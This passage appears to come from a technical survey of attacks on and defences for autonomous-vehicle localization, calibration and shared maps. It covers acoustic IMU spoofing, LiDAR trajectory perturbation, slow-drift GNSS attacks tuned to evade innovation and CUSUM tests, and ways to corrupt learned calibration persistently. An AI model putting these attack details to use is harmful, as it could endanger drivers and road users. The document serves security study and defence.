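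### False motion from the inertial sensors

The Kalman filter uses inertial data to predict the car's movement between position measurements, so false inertial data corrupt the prediction. Most inertial sensors contain tiny moving structures with a natural frequency. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which sound at that frequency makes the structure vibrate, and the sensor then reports acceleration or rotation that isn't there. Electromagnetic interference can have a similar effect by inducing false signals in the sensor's wiring or circuits. Both attacks need a source close to the sensor and well aligned with it, and they can be weakened by background noise and by the sensor's mounting and shielding. A car's other sensors would also correct many of the resulting errors. Makers of drone controllers fit several inertial sensors with different natural frequencies, so that one tone cannot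 disturb them all equally. These attacks may matter most for disabling a defence, since several checks on satellite and LiDAR positions rely on correct inertial data.

### How a false path distorts the LiDAR data

A wrong estimate of the car's movement also corrupts the motion correction of each LiDAR sweep, and so the data that the object detector receives. If T_n is the car's pose when it measured point p_n, and T_A is its pose at the instant to which the software corrects the whole sweep, the corrected point is

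p = T_A⁻¹ T_n p_n

In *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an attacker falsifies these poses. They divided each nuScenes sweep into 100 parts and gave each part its own pose error, chosen to degrade the PointRCNN detector as much as possible. The table gives average precision for the cars that are easiest to detect.

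| Change to the car's path | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Random position noise, typically 10 cm | 17.0 |
| Chosen position errors of up to 10 cm | 11.7 |
| Chosen position errors that vary smoothly | 12.5 |
| Chosen rotation errors of roughly half a degree | 2.4 |
| Chosen position and rotation errors together | 0.2 |

The errors also degraded a second detector, which the researchers had not used to design them. Its mAP fell from 35.4 to 20.6 with position errors alone and to 14.8 with both kinds of error.

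Zhang and colleagues object that the attacker would need the victim's own LiDAR data. The row for random noise weakens this objection, because random errors require no such data and account for most of the damage that position errors cause.

Getting the errors into the car is harder. If an attacker shifts every pose in a sweep by the same distance, T_A and T_n shift equally and the error cancels. Only an error that changes during the sweep distorts the points, and a sweep in nuScenes lasts a twentieth of a second. Li and colleagues had labelled data only twice a second, so they treated each sweep as if it lasted half a second. An error that grows by 10 centimetres in half a second implies a false speed of 0.2 metres per second. In a real sweep, the same distortion implies a false speed of 2 metres per second, which the car should be able to detect by checking the wheel speed.

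Apollo's filter receives a satellite position once a second, which is far too infrequent to give each part of a sweep a different error. Autoware's distortion corrector doesn't use satellite positions, so a false one wouldn't affect it directly. Li and colleagues did not spoof any satellite signals. Their results are good evidence that detectors are very sensitive to errors in motion correction, but weak evidence that a satellite spoofer could cause those errors. An attacker who can corrupt the inertial data or the timestamps of individual points could cause them more directly.

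### Defending the satellite position

Authenticated satellite signals defend against forgery but leave replay attacks possible, as Shen and colleagues note. The satellite adds cryptographic data that a receiver can verify, as Europe's Galileo satellites now do for civilian users, and a forger without the key can't produce valid data. But a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, and an attacker can delay genuine signals without altering them, as with signed clock messages.

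A receiver can also check for physical signs of a false signal, such as unusual strength or signals from several satellites arriving from the same direction. Shen and colleagues warn that more advanced spoofers can evade these checks.

A check that combines the carrier phase with inertial data is harder to evade. The carrier is the radio wave underlying the satellite signal. In the main civilian GPS signal, its wavelength is about 19 centimetres, and a receiver can measure its phase to a small fraction of that. When a car goes over a bump, its antenna moves by a centimetre or two, which shows up in both the phase of genuine signals and the inertial data. A spoofer down the road can't predict every bump, so its signals won't reflect these small movements. The check needs a receiver that reports phase, a clear enough signal and inertial data that hasn't been tampered with.

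### Checking the position against the lane

A camera can measure the car's distance from the lane lines without using satellites or a map. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing this distance with the fused position, but do not test the idea in *Drift with Devil*. Apollo's position is normally correct to about 5 centimetres, and FusionRipper has to create an error of at least 90 centimetres to push the car off a local road. Even a lane detector with an error of 20 or 30 centimetres should therefore reveal the difference before the car leaves the road.

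In 2020, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate cameras, and Autoware did not use it at all. Autoware has since gained a method that aligns road markings in camera images with the map. Tanaka and colleagues expect this method to resist their attack because the attack hardly affects road markings, but they did not test it.

Lane lines reveal only sideways errors. A five-metre error along the road, like the one that sent the simulated car into the opposing lane, leaves the car's distance from the lines unchanged. Lines can also be worn or missing, and the software must allow for intended lane changes. The comparison also depends on the camera's calibration, because a one-degree yaw error misplaces a line 10 metres ahead by 17 centimetres. An attacker can also paint or place false markings, but these would have to agree with the false position.

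Detecting the attack does not restore a correct position estimate. A car without a reliable estimate may have to stop in a motorway lane because it can't find the shoulder. Shen and colleagues therefore consider even a perfect detector only a partial defence.

### Checking LiDAR against motion

Nagata and colleagues tested a defence, ISD-SLAM, that lets the car keep estimating its position for a while during an attack. It compares the speed and direction of travel from LiDAR matching with those from inertial sensors. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it discards the LiDAR result, continues on inertial data, and restarts the matching when the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacked cases. It also prevented the sudden growth in position error.

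Inertial data alone can track position accurately only for a short time. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² causes a position error of 0.6 metres after five seconds and 2.5 metres after ten. Wheel-speed data would slow this growth, but a car that an attacker can follow for two minutes needs another source of position corrections. The researchers had to tune the detector's weights and threshold in simulation beforehand, which they say remains difficult when the route is unknown. ISD-SLAM would probably find a slow drift harder to detect than the abrupt errors it was designed for, because the threshold must be high enough to allow for ordinary sensor noise.

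Other defences address particular ways of altering the LiDAR data. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature, which makes it much harder for an attacker to inject points at chosen positions with a laser. This doesn't help when an attacker hides real objects, because the remaining points are genuine. Lao and colleagues retrained their three networks on up to 1,000 attacked samples and largely restored their accuracy, but they tested them on the same kind of attack. They also suggest looking for objects that appear in the camera image but not in the LiDAR data. That comparison uses the extrinsic calibration between the two sensors, so it is only as reliable as the calibration file.

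Tanaka and colleagues suggest splitting each sweep into parts, matching each part to the map separately and comparing the resulting positions. A false wall would affect only some of the parts. The researchers have not yet tested this, and the extra matching would take computing time.

They also suggest giving LiDAR matching less weight in the filter when its match score is poor. This is sensible if only the LiDAR is under attack, but it shifts weight to the other sources, and FusionRipper depends on periods when that happens. An attacker could hide roadside features to weaken the match and spoof the satellite position at the same time. In the Autoware test by Lao and colleagues, satellite positions brought the car back to its true path. A combined attack, which none of these studies tested, would remove that correction.

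## Why does corrupted stored state outlast the attack?

How long an error lasts depends less on the length of the attack than on where the vehicle stores the false value. When a satellite spoofer stops transmitting, correct position readings usually bring the vehicle's estimate back to its true position. They don't correct a false angle in a calibration file. The vehicle loads the file every time it starts and uses the angle until a person or a program replaces it.

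### From one frame to a whole fleet

| What the vehicle holds | How long it normally keeps it | What clears an error |
|---|---|---|
| Images, LiDAR sweeps and single detections | One frame, about 0.1 seconds | The next correct frame |
| Ego pose, speed and object tracks | Seconds, in a filter or tracker | Correct measurements that the filter accepts, or a restart |
| Learned parameters, such as a steering offset | From one drive to the next | Enough correct driving data, or a reset |
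| Calibration files, camera time offsets and expected errors | Until service | A new calibration, or a correct older file |
| Shared maps | Until the next map update | A corrected map, delivered to every car |

Filters can take longer than seconds to recover from an attack. The localization attacks described earlier can leave a filter rejecting correct positions, or a map matcher searching the wrong part of the map.

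Errors can also move into longer-lived storage. Suppose false inertial data make a car misjudge its direction of travel for two minutes. The filter recovers soon after the data return to normal. But if online calibration used that direction to estimate a camera's angle and saved the result, the stored angle stays wrong. If the car also reports lane lines to a map service, the error may reach other cars. An attacker who can disturb a sensor for only a few minutes therefore gains much more if the vehicle saves an affected estimate in that time.

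### How a learned value goes wrong and recovers

A simple rule for learning a value from driving data is

b(k+1) = (1 − g)·b(k) + g·z(k)

Here b(k) is the stored value after k updates, z(k) is the latest measurement, and g is the learning rate, which sets the weight of each new measurement. This is the Kalman filter's update with a fixed gain.

If a stored yaw angle is correct, g is 0.01, and an attack then biases every measurement by 1°, the stored angle is wrong by 1 − 0.99ⁿ degrees after n updates. The error is 0.10° after 10 updates, 0.39° after 50 and 0.63° after 100. An error of 0.63° shifts the estimated position of a car 100 metres ahead by 1.1 metres, more than the 0.8-metre margin.

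If every later measurement is correct, the error shrinks by 1% with each update. It takes 69 updates to halve and 184 to fall to 0.1°, so the recovery takes longer than the attack. If the car updates the angle once a minute, 184 updates take about three hours of driving. A lower learning rate would make the angle harder to corrupt but slow the recovery just as much.

Some software instead takes a plain average of all its measurements. A Kalman filter in effect does the same if it starts with no prior knowledge and assumes that the value never changes. If the first 100 measurements are biased by 1°, it takes 900 correct ones to bring the error in the average down to 0.1°. Just after a service or reset is therefore a good time for an attack, because the first data have a lasting influence.

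The car can recover only if it keeps learning. If it saves the 0.63° error and stops learning, the error will be the same in a month. Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras* tells owners to clear the calibration by hand if a camera has shifted, for example because someone replaced the windscreen. This suggests the car doesn't always find the new angle by itself.

The harm can therefore come long after the attack. A yaw error of 0.63° may make little difference at low speed in a town but matter weeks later on a motorway. Recordings from just before a crash would then show no interference with the sensors, the network or the clocks. To find the cause, investigators would need a history of the stored values, with the time and origin of each change. The delay is also a disadvantage for the attacker, who can't choose where the error will matter or who will be nearby.

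A stored error also undermines redundancy. Suppose a planner and a separate emergency braking system each miss a hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million encounters. If both load the same false calibration file, they can misplace the same car in the same way, even if different teams wrote the two programs, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

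A monitor can even keep an error in place. One that discards measurements more than 0.5° from the stored angle would have stopped the attack in the example, because the false measurements started 1° away. But if someone writes an error of 0.63° directly into the file, the correct measurements are 0.63° from the stored angle, so the monitor discards them and the stored angle is never corrected.

### What openpilot keeps between drives

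openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, which runs on a small device behind the windscreen. comma.ai's *Safety* page describes it as a Level 2 system, so a driver has to pay attention at all times. It is a useful example because its code is public, including the parts that learn, save and reload parameters. The details below come from an older copy of the code in comma.ai's documentation, and may have changed by later releases such as *openpilot 0.11*.

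Openpilot converts a planned curve into a steering angle using three values that vary between cars. The steering ratio is how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn. The angle offset is the measured steering angle when the car drives straight, which would be zero if the measurement had no error. Tyre stiffness affects how sharply the car turns at a given steering angle. The program in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* estimates all three with a Kalman filter, from the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn. It updates these estimates only when the car is above a minimum speed and the steering wheel is within 45 degrees of centre.

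The program saved its estimates once a minute. At the next start it loaded them if they came from the same car model and if the steering ratio was between half and twice the standard value for that model. Otherwise it went back to the defaults. These checks catch gross errors and a device moved to another car, but a steering ratio 40% too high would pass.

The program loaded the angle offset without applying a limit. While the car was driving, a separate check marked the program's output as invalid if the offset grew too large, but the program saved its values every minute even if they failed that check. An offset that was wrong but within the limit would have carried over to the next drive without warning.

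The software reset its tyre stiffness estimate to the standard value at the start of every drive. According to a comment in the code, the estimate can fall in wet conditions and then be too low on the next drive, and the software has no way to detect this. The developers were dealing with rain, but the same reasoning applies to an attack, because relearning a saved value is safer than reusing it when software can't tell whether it is still right.

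The code also limits the filter's uncertainty by repeatedly feeding the current steering ratio and stiffness back into it as weak measurements. Without this feedback, uncertainty would keep growing on long straight roads, where driving provides little information about the steering ratio, and the estimates could then change rapidly. The developers added the feedback for stability, but it probably also makes false data less effective, since FusionRipper exploited periods when a filter had become uncertain.

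In a car with a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, an error of one degree in the steering angle offset turns the road wheels by 0.07 degrees. At 30 metres per second, ignoring tyre slip, the car would move almost 0.8 metres sideways in two seconds. openpilot would normally detect the drift through its camera and steer back, so a constant pull to one side is more likely than the car leaving its lane. A false turn rate of half a degree per second at 20 metres per second could be enough to produce this offset, unless the localization software recognized the inertial sensor as the source. These figures are calculated from the car's geometry and do not come from a demonstrated attack.

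openpilot also limits how hard it can steer. According to *Safety*, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which is meant to leave an attentive driver time to react. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its software needs to be stricter about what it saves.

openpilot learns the angle of its camera as well. It estimates pitch and yaw from the direction in which the camera appears to move through the scene. According to *selfdrive.locationd package*, it assumes that roll is zero and doesn't correct the image for it. Qodo's *Testing Camera-Odometry Calibration Implementation in OpenPilot* reproduces comma.ai's tests of this process. At the start of a drive, the program reloads the saved angles and a count of the blocks of data behind them. It ignores data from low speeds and sharp turns.

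The most relevant test covers sudden changes in pitch and yaw. If either shifts by 10% more than the permitted amount, the program discards the old calibration and starts again from the new data. If both shift by 10% less than the permitted amount, it accepts the new data and its status remains "calibrated".

The program discards its stored calibration after a shift that stays above a set limit for long enough. This works well for an owner who has remounted the device, but it is weaker against an attacker. The program treats a false shift just under the limit as ordinary data, and a larger one that lasts long enough would make it replace a correct calibration with a false one. The tests don't cover a series of small shifts that together exceed the limit.

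### When automatic correction makes calibration worse

Automatic correction can do damage without an attacker. In *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, Ma and Yan took 27 recordings from the driving dataset Argoverse 2, added known errors to the camera–LiDAR calibration and let software correct them. The software picked out LiDAR points where the distance jumps, as at the edge of an object, then searched for the calibration that placed those points closest to edges in the camera image.

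With mild errors, the correction raised the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24° and the position error by 25 centimetres. Severe rotation errors hardly changed (7.52° to 7.34°), but the position error grew by 13 centimetres.

The search succeeded in minimizing its score, but a low score did not reliably indicate a correct calibration. In 93% of a sample of the mild cases, the software found a wrong calibration that scored better than the true one. Outdoor images contain many edges from leaves, road texture and shadows that are unrelated to jumps in distance. After the software tried to correct the mild errors, the LiDAR points were about 12 pixels from the nearest image edge, compared with 15 for the true calibration, but the median point was 147 pixels from its correct position.

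Combining 20 frames reduced severe rotation errors by 2.5° but added 18 centimetres to the position error, and it still made mild rotation errors 2.6° worse. The researchers also trained a network to find the edges that correspond to jumps in distance, and tested it with 20 frames on nine recordings it had not been trained on. Severe rotation errors fell by 5.2° and mild ones hardly changed, but in the mild cases the position error grew by 33 centimetres. Some of these corrections would have passed a check of rotation alone.

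Ma and Yan then looked for a gate that would accept only the good corrections. The original software's confidence score mainly separated severe cases from mild ones and was a poor guide to whether a particular correction was good. Its AUC was 0.75 over all cases but only 0.51, barely better than chance, among the mild cases alone.

Agreement between repeated attempts was a better signal. The researchers solved each problem from six starting points and measured how far apart the answers were. With 20 frames, this gave AUCs of 0.81 for mild errors and 0.76 for severe ones. The measure ranked corrections fairly well, but the gate also needed a threshold that would admit some helpful corrections and almost never admit a harmful one when the calibration was already right. No threshold did this for the 2,748 proposed corrections from 15 recordings, so the gate admitted no corrections.

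They tested the consequences on another 15 recordings, using a program that estimates the vehicle's path from camera and LiDAR data. The table gives averages over correct, mildly wrong and severely wrong starting calibrations. Reprojection error is the distance between where features appear in the image and where the estimated motion predicts them. A vehicle can calculate it without knowing its true path.

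| Calibration used | Path error | Reprojection error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, never corrected | 7.5 m | 1.973 pixels |
| Always corrected | 20.5 m | 1.942 pixels |
| Corrected only if the gate agreed | 7.5 m | 1.973 pixels |
| True calibration | 4.5 m | 1.981 pixels |

The reprojection error was lowest when the path was worst and highest with the true calibration. A monitor relying on this number would have missed a path error of 20 metres. The differences are a few hundredths of a pixel, which is too small to prove that a monitor would select the wrong calibration.

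The path errors themselves are weak evidence of how a production car would perform. The program had no inertial data and was 4.5 metres off even with perfect calibration, on recordings that were mostly 50 frames or somewhat longer. The drift was synthetic, and the researchers used a single camera. The correction software was also much weaker than some other methods, such as Borer and colleagues' method. The software could search almost 14 degrees in each direction, so a narrower range would have limited the damage.

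The experiment is therefore poor evidence against online calibration in general, but it is a good reason to test any such method from a correct starting point. When Ma and Yan did this on nuScenes, the software moved the calibration 8 to 10 degrees away from the true value in more than 90% of scenes, so a vehicle that saved such a result would have overwritten a correct calibration with a wrong one.

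### Maps that many cars share

A map error can spread beyond one vehicle, and how long it lasts can depend on which part of the map is wrong. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sorts map contents by how quickly they change. The positions of cars and pedestrians change within seconds, a fallen tree within minutes and roadworks within hours. Lanes, traffic signals and the shape of the road change over days or longer. A false report of a fallen tree should soon expire, but a false lane edge could remain for a long time because the map's users expect lanes to stay where they are.

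Professional survey vehicles make accurate maps, but they are too expensive to send down every road often, so companies and researchers are turning to crowd-sourcing. Ordinary cars record what they observe, a server combines their reports, and the cars receive the updated map. Wijaya and colleagues consider the data's high uncertainty the main drawback.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on the map that a car builds for itself while driving. The map comes from neural networks that draw road edges and lane lines from camera images. These networks tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. Even without an attack, in 100 scenes where the sides differed, such as forks and merges, one network drew about a third as symmetrical and another drew 60. An attacker who interferes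 with the cameras from the roadside at such a place can make the network draw a straight edge where the road forks.

On nuScenes, the attack reduced map accuracy by at most 9.9%, but it hid turns, which kept the planner from reaching its destination in up to 44% of the scenes. A variant that made turns appear too early raised the share of planned paths that hit a real road boundary to as much as 27%. The attack also worked in five places with a real test vehicle.

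Lou and colleagues warn that a car could upload such a map and mislead every vehicle that uses the shared version, but they did not test this. They also mention earlier work that altered maps to mislead trajectory prediction, but that attack was digital and required access to the servers.

A false lane edge would spread only if it survived the server's comparison with other reports. If one car in 20 reports an edge 2 metres from its true position, the average moves by 10 centimetres and the median hardly moves. Wijaya and colleagues also describe systems that choose contributors by trust score, or by their routes, cost and the number of map features they observe. A trust score could exclude a car that repeatedly sends bad data.

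These defences are weaker against an object at the roadside, because it could mislead every car that passes. All 20 reports would then agree and come from trustworthy cars. It isn't clear that one object could do this, since passing cars have different cameras, software and viewing angles. Cars can also reinforce errors in the shared map. A car that uses the map to find its position, and then reports where the lane lines are, can send the map's error back to the server as a new observation.

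Once someone notices a false entry, a shared map is easier to repair than a fleet of miscalibrated cars, because the operator can correct one copy and send it out. Offline cars keep the old map until they reconnect. The operator also needs an independent source for the correct position, such as a survey vehicle.

### Limiting what a vehicle stores

Carmakers can limit how far learning may move a stored value, but a limit measured from the current value doesn't prevent slow drift. Suppose the software ignores any measurement more than 0.5° from the stored angle, with a learning rate of 0.01. An attacker who stays just inside the limit can still move the angle by about 0.005° per update, or 1° in 200 updates. If the stored angle must instead stay within 0.4° of the factory value, it can't drift further than that, however long the attack lasts. openpilot has a limit of this kind in a separate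 program that learns how the car responds to steering torque, which keeps one value within 30% of its preset. The drawback is that a car with a tight limit can't adapt if a kerb strike turns the camera by two degrees. The software would have to detect that the angle had reached the limit, and the car would need servicing.

A carmaker can also require more evidence before the car accepts a value. The method in NVIDIA's *Self-Calibration* collects many estimates of each parameter in a histogram and accepts a value only when the histogram has enough estimates and a single clear peak. A short attack would add a second, smaller peak and delay acceptance, but a long attack with a constant bias could produce a clear peak at the wrong value.

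Trial use goes further by having the vehicle calculate a new value for a while without using it to drive. comma.ai did this with the delay between a steering command and the car's response, which varies even between cars of the same model. *openpilot 0.9.9* learned the delay but did not act on it. After the developers checked the data that came back, *openpilot 0.10* began to use the learned values. The trial tested the learning method across the fleet, but not the values each car would learn afterwards.

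A car could test individual values by comparing them with a reference. NVIDIA evaluates its steering-offset calibration by deriving a reference value from several hours of data and checking whether short periods of driving give the same result. A car could make the same comparison before it saves a new offset, provided the attacker had not also influenced the reference. This check would delay legitimate corrections, so a car whose camera really had moved would keep using the wrong angle until the check finished. In Ma and Yan's experiment, refusing every correction left the path error at 7.5 metres, whereas perfect calibration would have reduced it to 4.5 metres.

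Signing each saved version blocks unauthorized changes but, as with calibration files, doesn't show that the value is correct. If each version also carries a date and a record of the program or workshop that wrote it, investigators can trace the authorized changes. But manufacturers have to issue and protect keys for every workshop that may calibrate a car, including independent ones.

Rollback restores an earlier version, so the vehicle must keep a copy that the learning software can't overwrite. Depth cameras made for robots and other devices differ in whether they keep one. According to RealSense's *Inquire to reset factory format at D435i*, a user who has stored a bad calibration can always recover the original. The older OAK-D-Lite kept only one calibration. In *failed to factory reset oakd lite*, the user nskde99 recalibrated the camera, thought the old values had worked better, and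 asked whether there was any way to get them back.

Choosing the right version is harder in a car. In the learning-rate example, a copy saved halfway through the attack would already be wrong by 0.39°. The factory value predates the attack, but it no longer applies if a workshop has since replaced the camera. Rollback also conflicts with replay protection, because a car that rejects outdated files to stop an attacker from restoring one will also reject a legitimate older file. The manufacturer can avoid this by reissuing the old values with a new version number and signature.

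A scheduled reset limits how long a learned error can last, even if nobody detects it. Resetting causes little disruption for tyre stiffness, which openpilot learns again on each drive, but much more for cameras. Tesla says camera calibration typically takes 20 to 25 miles and is fastest on a straight road with several clearly marked lanes. Until it is complete, some features are unavailable, including automatic emergency braking. For someone who drives 20 miles a day, a daily reset would leave those features off nearly all the time. The new calibration would also depend entirely on recent data, which gives an attacker another chance to influence it. For camera angles, a signed baseline with a fixed limit around it is probably better than frequent resets, as long as the baseline was right when the factory or workshop stored it.

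## Which corruptions can consistency checks not see?

An innovation test rejects a false position only if that position differs enough from the filter's prediction. This works well against sudden errors, but an attacker can choose errors that stay close to the prediction, and some errors fit every measurement the vehicle has.

### Testing one measurement at a time

The outlier test described earlier for one coordinate extends to measurements with several components, such as a position in three dimensions. It then calculates

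g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

where r is the innovation and S is its expected covariance, a matrix of the components' variances and the way they vary together. Dividing by S puts every component on the same scale. If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, g follows a chi-square distribution. For a measurement with m components, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give its mean as m and its variance as 2m.

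The threshold is usually the value that g exceeds 5% of the time in normal operation. For one component, this is the 3.841 used earlier. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) uses 7.81 for a LiDAR position, which has three components, and 12.59 for a satellite receiver's position and velocity, which together have six.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a source that reports ten times a second crosses the threshold about every two seconds with no attack, so software can't treat each crossing as an attack. The drone autopilot PX4 ignores any measurement that crosses the threshold and treats a long run of rejections as a sign of spoofing or a fault, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025).

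### A drift that passes the test

Suppose a car receives its position from a single source ten times a second and has accurate motion data. The filter's gain is 0.2, and innovations normally have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. An attacker shifts the reported position one centimetre further to the left with every measurement. The table leaves out the noise.

| Measurement | False offset | Innovation | Amount added to g | Error in the estimate |
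|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.01 | 0.2 cm |
| 5 | 5 cm | 3.4 cm | 0.11 | 2.3 cm |
| 10 | 10 cm | 4.5 cm | 0.20 | 6.4 cm |
| 20 | 20 cm | 4.9 cm | 0.24 | 16 cm |
| 40 | 40 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.25 | 36 cm |
| 84 | 84 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.25 | 80 cm |

The estimate follows the false position a few centimetres behind, so the innovation levels off at 5 centimetres. After 8.4 seconds the error reaches the full 0.8-metre margin. By then the average of g has risen only from 3 to 3.25, and the share of measurements with g above the 7.81 threshold has risen from 5% to about 6.5%. The filter therefore rejects five or six measurements during the attack, where four would be normal. A sudden shift of 80 centimetres would have added 64 to g, and the filter would have rejected it at once.

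If the attacker now holds the offset steady, the estimate settles on the false position. The innovation shrinks to about half a centimetre within ten more measurements and looks normal again.

### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative test looks for a small shift that persists. The best known is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s. Applied to g, it keeps a running total

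C(k) = max(0, C(k−1) + g(k) − b)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold, after which C returns to zero. The constant b has to be larger than the normal average of g, or the total would grow until it caused a false alarm. Murguia and Ruths calculate how much damage an attacker can do without triggering this test or the single-measurement one, and they expect the use of history to help most against small, persistent attacks.

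Adding up g over many measurements would help little in the example, because squaring the innovation discards its direction and a rise of 0.25 in g is small beside its standard deviation of 2.4. The rise would take roughly 900 measurements to stand out by three standard deviations, by which time the estimate would be about 9 metres off. Adding up the sideways innovations with their signs works much better, because the drift always pushes the same way. After 44 measurements their average is 4.5 centimetres, three times its expected error, and the estimate is 40 centimetres off.

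A simpler version counts only the signs of the innovations. In the example, about 69% of the sideways innovations would point left, instead of the normal half. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) pairs such a test with CUSUM, because an attacker can change the size of the innovations while keeping their signs random. According to the paper, an attacker can also stay within CUSUM's limits.

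The attacker can also slow down. At half a centimetre per measurement, the signed total needs about 150 measurements to reach three standard deviations, and by then the estimate is 74 centimetres off. The slower drift gets almost twice as far before the test detects it, although the attacker has to keep it up for 15 seconds. A cumulative test therefore limits the drift's speed much better than its distance. To limit the distance, the car needs a second position source that the attacker isn't moving.

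### Attacks that leave the innovations almost unchanged

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, worked out when an attacker who controls some of the sensors can destabilize a system without alerting its detector. Their system is linear, with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and an automatic controller. Roughly, the attack works if some error grows by itself under the system's own dynamics and only corrupted sensors would reveal it. (Their web page now says that the proof of one theorem was wrong but that the theorem is correct.)

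A position error doesn't grow by itself, but it doesn't shrink either, and this is enough for a slower version of the attack. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) write the error that an attack causes as

ε(k+1) = A ε(k) − A K Δr(k)

where A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, K is the filter's gain and Δr is the shift in the innovation. If errors die away under A, a constant Δr causes a limited error. If they persist, as a position error does, each step adds another K·Δr. In the table, this is 0.2 × 5 centimetres, or one centimetre per measurement. The shift in the innovation is the same after five minutes as after five seconds, while the damage keeps growing.

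The test used a simulated small electric car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. The attacker could overwrite only the car's measured sideways position, and had learned from recordings of normal operation without knowing how the filter or the detector worked. The car strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.4 seconds outside a corridor of 0.9 metres either side. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the innovation test flagged 0.7% of measurements during the attack and 0.9% without it. On a truck simulator connected to real vehicle-network hardware, a similar attack changed the speed by 7.7 kilometres an hour.

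The attack was easier to detect than these alarm rates suggest. It lowered the average of g from 3.01 to 2.21, so a test for suspiciously small innovations might have found it. According to ud din and colleagues, it also evaded five intrusion detectors. It clearly evaded the two that monitored only the attacked signal, which flagged 0.1% of the attacked samples. The other three compared several signals and flagged 23 to 28%, which ud din and colleagues count as missing about three quarters of the attack. But if a detector normally flags 1% of samples, a rise to about 25% is evidence that something is wrong, provided the software counts the flags.

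### Errors that match a possible situation

Some attacks would pass any test, however the software combines the measurements. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack u undetectable if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

at all times t, for some starting states x₁ and x₂. Here y stands for the measurements. The left side is what the sensors report under attack, and the right side is what they would report with no attack from a different starting state. If the two are identical, nothing in the measurements distinguishes them.

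How hard it is for false readings to pass a consistency check depends on the monitor. A static monitor compares measurements taken at the same moment, so the false readings only have to match some possible state at each moment, even if the car could never have moved from one state to the next. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system moves, so the false readings must follow a path that the car could have driven. An active monitor adds small test signals to the controls and looks for the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this gives no advantage over a dynamic monitor against the worst-case attacker. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the attacker's offset, so an offset that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable with it. Noise makes the attack easier, because the false readings then only need to be statistically plausible.

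*Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) applies the same theory to false control inputs that change how a car turns. It finds that undetectable attacks of this kind are impossible if the measurements determine the car's state even when the input is unknown, a property called strong observability. This property depends partly on the car's sensors, so a designer can check for it before the car is built.

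### How many false sources a car can tolerate

Detecting that a source is wrong takes less redundancy than identifying which one. Suppose three independent sources put the car 12.0, 12.0 and 13.5 metres past a junction. If at most one is false, it must be the third. With only two sources, reporting 12.0 and 13.5, a consistency check can detect the conflict but can't identify which source is false.

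*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general rule that software can recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors. To tolerate one false source, a car therefore needs more than two sources whose readings change with its position. The car in the example has three, so it can tolerate one, but a car with two can't tolerate any.

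In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) express the rule in terms of observability, which means that the measurements over time determine the state uniquely. Recovery from s corrupted sensors is possible only if the state stays observable after removing any 2s sensors. The number is 2s because two different states could each fit the same data if a different set of s sensors were false. Only the sensors outside both sets can rule out either explanation, so those sensors alone must determine the state. No method can therefore guarantee recovery once half the sensors are corrupted.

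The number of sensors can overstate a car's redundancy. A car with a satellite receiver, LiDAR map matching, wheel-speed sensors and an IMU has only two sources of absolute position, because wheel speed and inertial data measure only movement. Without the satellite receiver and the map matching, nothing fixes the car's absolute position, so by the 2s rule it can't tolerate even one false source. A camera that measures the distance to mapped lane lines adds a third source for the sideways position, but the position along the road still has only two.

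In practice, the car is somewhat better off than this because the theory treats its starting position as unknown. A real car has a rough estimate of where it was a few seconds ago, so its motion data can serve as a third source until errors in that data build up.

A car can still act sensibly when two sources conflict. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains that if the state stays observable after removing any s sensors, but not any 2s, the data leave a finite list of possible states. The controller can then look for an action that is safe for all of them. If two sources disagree about a car's sideways position by less than 1.6 metres, the car can steer so that both possible positions lie within 0.8 metres of the lane's centre. If they disagree by more, steering can't keep both within that limit, and the car has to slow down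 or stop.

The 2s rule also assumes that the false sensors agree on one false state. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that, under certain conditions, recover the state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. For example, if three of five sensors report three different wrong positions, only the two correct ones match. An attacker who can coordinate the false readings can prevent this kind of recovery by making them agree.

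### One rotation applied to every sensor

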